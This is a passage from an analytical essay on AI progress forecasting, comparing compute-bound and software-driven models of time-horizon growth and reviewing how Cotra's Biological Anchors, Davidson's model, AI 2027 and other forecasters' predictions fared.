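The derivation holds only if time horizons and compute grew at constant rates, and later measurements fit that assumption poorly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Growth in OpenAI's computing capacity did not speed up to match. Capacity tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and roughly tripled again to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe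 investor worries*.

By 2026, horizons were growing tenfold a year while compute grew perhaps four- to fivefold. Under the old relationship between the two, that horizon growth would have required compute to grow about tenfold as well. Either something other than compute must have contributed, or horizons must have become more sensitive to compute.

A defender of the model can treat the extra growth as a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another forum post, predicted that such a boost would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year, but the actual boost has been larger. The seven-month trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, gives less than seven hours by September 2026. The best models reportedly reached about 40 hours, which puts them around 18 months ahead of the trend.

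The 40-hour result also counts against the version with diminishing returns, which puts one-week tasks seven years later than the old trend does. AI reached them ahead of that trend. But compute growth hasn't slowed yet, so the result doesn't show how a slowdown would affect the dates.

### If algorithms keep improving

The model also rules out a feedback loop in which software progress alone drives further progress. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only until such a loop takes over.

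In a version of the model that includes human researchers, labour has about two thirds of the weight in research and compute has one third, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference because hiring is slow.

AI could add research labour much faster than hiring. By the same figures, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. On top of hiring, AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about four every year. That rate is demanding but not absurd. Kokotajlo's August inputs have coding uplift rising from 2x to 6.3x in a year, a little over threefold, although coding is only part of research.

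The table compares the compute-bound model with a simpler one in which algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute. All columns start from a horizon that doubles every 4 months while compute grows fourfold a year.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithms slow with compute | Algorithms stay at 3x a year | Algorithms stay at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
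| 2.5x | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 4.7 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 5.5 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.4x | 16 months | 6.9 months | 6.0 months |
| No growth | never doubles | 9 months | 7.1 months |

A moderate slowdown leaves the two views fairly close together. They differ enormously if compute nearly stops growing.

The AI Futures Model lies between them, because its software progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. Software accounts for most of the progress in most of its simulations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that when the group replaced the *AI 2027* model, it lowered its projections for compute and staff, which delayed the superhuman coder by about a year. Counting experiment compute as an input to research added about another year. These delays are much shorter than the four and seven years in the compute-bound projection, though the two models assume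 different slowdowns and targets.

This view doesn't require software to improve itself without limit. In the model's median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress after full automation, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in only 38% of simulations. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in compute and staff to hold back progress, before counting AI's help with research, so they disagree with Whitfill and colleagues mostly about the size of that effect.

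The group's compute projections may also be too low. As of August, Lifland and colleagues had not updated them since December 2025, and Halstead had come to expect more investment. If the group is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is hard to explain with compute alone. In the compute-bound model, progress doubles in speed only if the yearly growth factor of compute is squared, for instance by rising from fourfold to 16-fold. Anthropic's compute spending is growing only about fourfold a year, although shifting chips towards experiments could account for part of the speedup.

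### What would tell the two views apart

As long as compute keeps growing at its current rate, both views predict the same trend. A clear slowdown in R&D compute, at one company or across the whole frontier, would help distinguish them if outsiders could still measure the models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more practical measure for this than time horizons, which METR may no longer be able to estimate by then. The top score on the index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, and by Ho and colleagues' figures about 45% of such gains come from training compute. If compute growth halved on the logarithmic scale and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the gain would fall to about 13 points a year. If algorithmic progress also halved, it would fall to about 8. These predictions differ by less than five points after one year, while the uncertainty range for a single model can span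 about seven. Two years of scores from several models would probably be enough to tell them apart.

Measuring algorithmic efficiency would test the two views more directly. If efficiency has been improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate would fall to about 1.9-fold within a year or so of the slowdown under the compute-bound model, but stay near 3.5-fold or rise under the software-driven view. Companies would have to publish the compute and performance of comparable training runs from before and after the slowdown. They would also have to report how much of the research AI was doing, because a strong contribution from AI could hide the effect of scarcer compute. If compute growth slows in 2028, as in OpenAI's 2025 forecast, the evidence should be available by 2030.

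## How earlier extrapolations fared

Some extrapolations are now old enough to compare with what happened, and their errors show which inputs mattered most. The best-known long-range one, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Biological Anchors

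Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing it. There are several ways to count this. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists six, with the weight Cotra gave each:

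| Anchor | Training compute (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short feedback | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium feedback | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long feedback | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

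The three neural network anchors assume a model about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, from seconds in the short case to years in the long one. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

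To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was a chance of about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Cotra shared the report as *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a note that the numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 Cotra's own median had moved to 2040.

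In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares these assumptions with later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%, a tripling each year.

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, used about 10^23 FLOP, so the target was roughly twelve orders of magnitude away. The table shows how long it would take to reach the target from mid-2020 at different growth rates. The two middle rows correct only one of Cotra's inputs.

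| Assumption | Growth per year | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6x | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| Correct compute only | 4.7x | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| Correct algorithms only | 8.3x | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Correct both | 10.7x | 11.7 years | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the ten years. Correcting compute alone removes fewer than four.

Cotra's median was ten years later than the first row. Most of that difference probably comes from the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025. The three growth rates for those years combine to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude would take almost 31 years, until 2051. So the forecast also depended on an early slowdown in spending, which has not happened either. Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to be growing about 1.4-fold a year by now, whereas Epoch AI currently estimates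 that the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold a year.

The figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. Cotra assumed slower progress than the study found, because researchers can work directly towards a benchmark score but had no way to measure progress towards a transformative model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study's benchmark was easy by then, and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered.

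Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had thought about least. nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, while making the broader complaint that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, later argued that the model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and computing prices as single values instead of ranges. The table supports this criticism. A range for algorithmic progress that included threefold a year would have put a probability of much more than 8% on dates close to 2030.

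### Davidson's model and the compute target

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that included AI speeding up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox re-ran the model in early 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates and got a date of about 2030.

New growth rates account for only part of that change. They moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date in the version Crox started from, to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks automated to all of them takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox judged that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and counted forward from there. This revision alone gave a date of 2032. Both revisions together gave late 2028, and an average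 of 2030 across more and less cautious scenarios.

The re-run supports the original framework less than it first appears to, because Crox reached 2030 only by lowering the target 5,000-fold. The lower target came from a judgement about what current AI can do, with no reference to the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, had rejected Cotra's targets from the start. He saw no reason to think that the computation in a brain, or in evolution, indicates how much compute an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. If he is right about the targets, averaging six of them does not help, because averaging only cancels errors in estimates that have some connection to the true value. The evolution anchor, for example, rests on a guess that the average ancestor had the brain of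 a nematode worm, and it exceeds the lifetime anchor by a factor of 10^13.

The choice of anchor mattered as much as the error in growth. Cotra's short and long neural network anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, or nine years at Cotra's growth rate, and the average happened to land in the middle. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He says the dates would barely have changed if Cotra had used only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with feedback over hours to days. He adds that differences between the anchors matter little over twelve orders of magnitude, which is too generous given the nine-year gap.

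Nobody has built transformative AI, so we don't yet know whether Cotra's middle estimate of the compute it requires, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used, was right. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute will have risen from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to between 10^30 and 10^31 by the end of 2027. If the forecasts that AI can replace the best human researchers by then are right, and transformative AI follows soon after, Cotra's estimate was too high by a factor of more than 10,000. One of the first readers to comment on Cotra's draft praised the framework but thought the requirement should be substantially lower, and worried that it might fall faster than Cotra projected.

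It is less clear whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new approach. Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 a change in the trend, but one too small to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Still, those models improved far more than their training compute would suggest. Cotra's framework can account for this if forecasters count the extra improvement as algorithmic progress, but algorithmic progress is hard to extrapolate if it includes every unexpected gain.

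### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dozens of checkable predictions for specific months, so its authors can measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means that reality is on schedule, and 50% means that it takes two months to cover what the scenario covers in one. Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 65%, from February 2026, summarises very uneven results:

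- On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had mistakenly put on the website.
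- The speed-up that AI gives to research was behind schedule, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

The result depends about as much on the averaging method as on the data. Averaging by category gives 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse indicator, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

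In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%, but they also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. They also graded AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models, instead of using one estimate for both. The predictions they removed included SWE-bench, which had one of the slowest results, so part of the apparent acceleration between February and August may come from the new list. The February data also already fell inside the August range under the other way of averaging.

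Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace gives a date for the Automated Coder (AC). At 75%, the group expects AC in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario in which AC arrives about 20 months after publication in April 2025, since 20 months of the scenario would take 27 months at 75% and 33 at 60%. The full range of 70–90% gives dates from February to August 2027. This range is short for an AI forecast because a long stretch of the scenario has already passed and only the remainder is uncertain.

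The calculation assumes that the pace will stay constant. In February, the group also repeated it with slower growth in training compute and staff. This put the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, six to twelve months later than at a constant pace. In August, Kokotajlo gave the method little weight, moving his forecast forward by one month because of it.

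In August, Lifland and colleagues graded AI's contribution to research as far behind the other metrics, with little more than surveys and small experiments to go on. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's real contribution may have grown quickly in between, but most of the change in the grade came from the new source of evidence.

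The scenario looks much too fast when compared with real work. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 114 times as long as those Google observes in its own. The group's grading doesn't measure this gap because it compares the scenario with METR's tasks.

Outside AI capabilities, the scenario's record is mixed. The section on early 2026, which described coding automation, was close to what happened. In the section on mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, but as far as the group knows, this has not happened. The scenario was most wrong about how much the public would care about AI.

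### Who underestimated progress

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of the clearest cases.

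| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
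| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks but was still far off. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of reaching the maths milestone by December 2027.

Todd names two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also extrapolated low benchmark scores linearly. Near the bottom of a benchmark's S-curve, each equal step in capability multiplies the score by about the same factor, so a score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year should be near 8% a year later. A forecaster who adds another two points expects 6%, and the error grows every year until the score nears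 the middle of its range.

Leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd calls this a small error, which is fair for short forecasts. But if the delay grows in proportion, something they promise in two years could take six. The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 differ within that range.

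Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in combined AI revenue for the end of 2026 may have been too high. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a best score of 88% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual best score was 81%.

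### Tasks lasting several days by 2030

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that if the time-horizon trend continued, AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and tasks of several days by 2030. At the time, AI could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and this length had doubled every seven months for six years.

The projection was out of date almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and according to Todd the frontier passed three hours in April. The seven-month trend, starting from 30 minutes in February 2026, doesn't reach three hours until August 2027, sixteen months after the date Todd gives.

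Taking "several days" to mean three working days, or 24 hours, shows how each input affects the later date:

| Starting point | Doubling time | 24-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, February 2026 | 7 months | May 2029 |
| 3 hours, April 2026 | 7 months | January 2028 |
| 3 hours, April 2026 | 3.6 months | March 2027 |

The newer starting point brings the date forward by sixteen months, and the faster doubling time brings it forward by another ten. The starting point mattered more here, as expected from the date formula when the target is only a few doublings away. METR's 3.6-month doubling time describes time horizons in general, so the last row assumes that the 80% horizon is growing at the same rate.

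AI may already have reached that level on benchmark tasks, since Naam infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 from benchmark scores. The 12-minute figure for delegated work inside OpenAI is well short of even the several-hour level. So the February projection is years too slow for benchmark tasks and may be too fast for real ones. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the test tasks might overstate progress.

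METR's first projection also looks too late. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extended the trend and projected a 50% horizon of one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best models reached 40 hours in September 2026, as The Information reported, they would reach one work-month in April 2027 at the recent rate or in November 2027 at the older, slower rate, both before the projected range begins.

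*The Customer Is the Builder* repeats this test deliberately by fitting a trend only to models released before coding agents became common. That trend also understated later progress. The paper's fit to recent models, which ends in April 2026, predicted 50% success on work-week tasks around December 2026, close to what The Information reported.

### Whether the errors reveal a lasting bias

AI progress has repeatedly been faster than forecasters expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a large 2022 tournament whose participants, superforecasters most of all, underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year, and the best models reportedly reached about that length by September. This is reasonable evidence that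 forecasts by people who don't follow AI closely, and forecasts based on long-run averages, tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

The failed forecasts are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nearly all the forecasts in Todd's comparison cover the same eighteen months, and most were too slow because the acceleration of 2024 lasted. If growth had returned to the seven-month trend in 2025, many would have been about right and the boldest ones too fast. Because these dozens of forecasts depend on one event, they amount to little more than one observation. Two of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell outside the stated interval. Both were too slow, but two misses by an unbiased forecaster would be in the same direction half the time.

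The AI Futures Project's revisions show how quickly an apparent bias can reverse. Through 2025 the group kept finding that its model had projected progress too fast, and moved its dates later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them earlier. In August, Lifland wrote that he had been right to put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than the group's old model's date of December 2028, because of mistakes he could not foresee. By November he expected an even more capable AI, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Anyone who had adjusted the group's forecasts for past errors at the end of 2025 would have moved them in the wrong direction.

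Correcting for past underestimates can also count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who now uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, where others used seven in 2025, has already accounted for them. Moving the date even earlier because "forecasts are always too slow" makes sense only if growth is likely to speed up further. There is a case for that at Anthropic, but it rests on the evidence about AI-assisted research, not on forecasting records.

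The record also provides little evidence about the milestones. The forecasts that have come due concern benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and mathematical problems, and none required forecasters to decide what level of a trend corresponds to AC. Forecasters who expected little change outside the laboratory, such as in employment and GDP, were right. Forecasters can underestimate benchmark progress by a year or two and still overestimate how soon systems with those scores will be able to replace a company's engineers.
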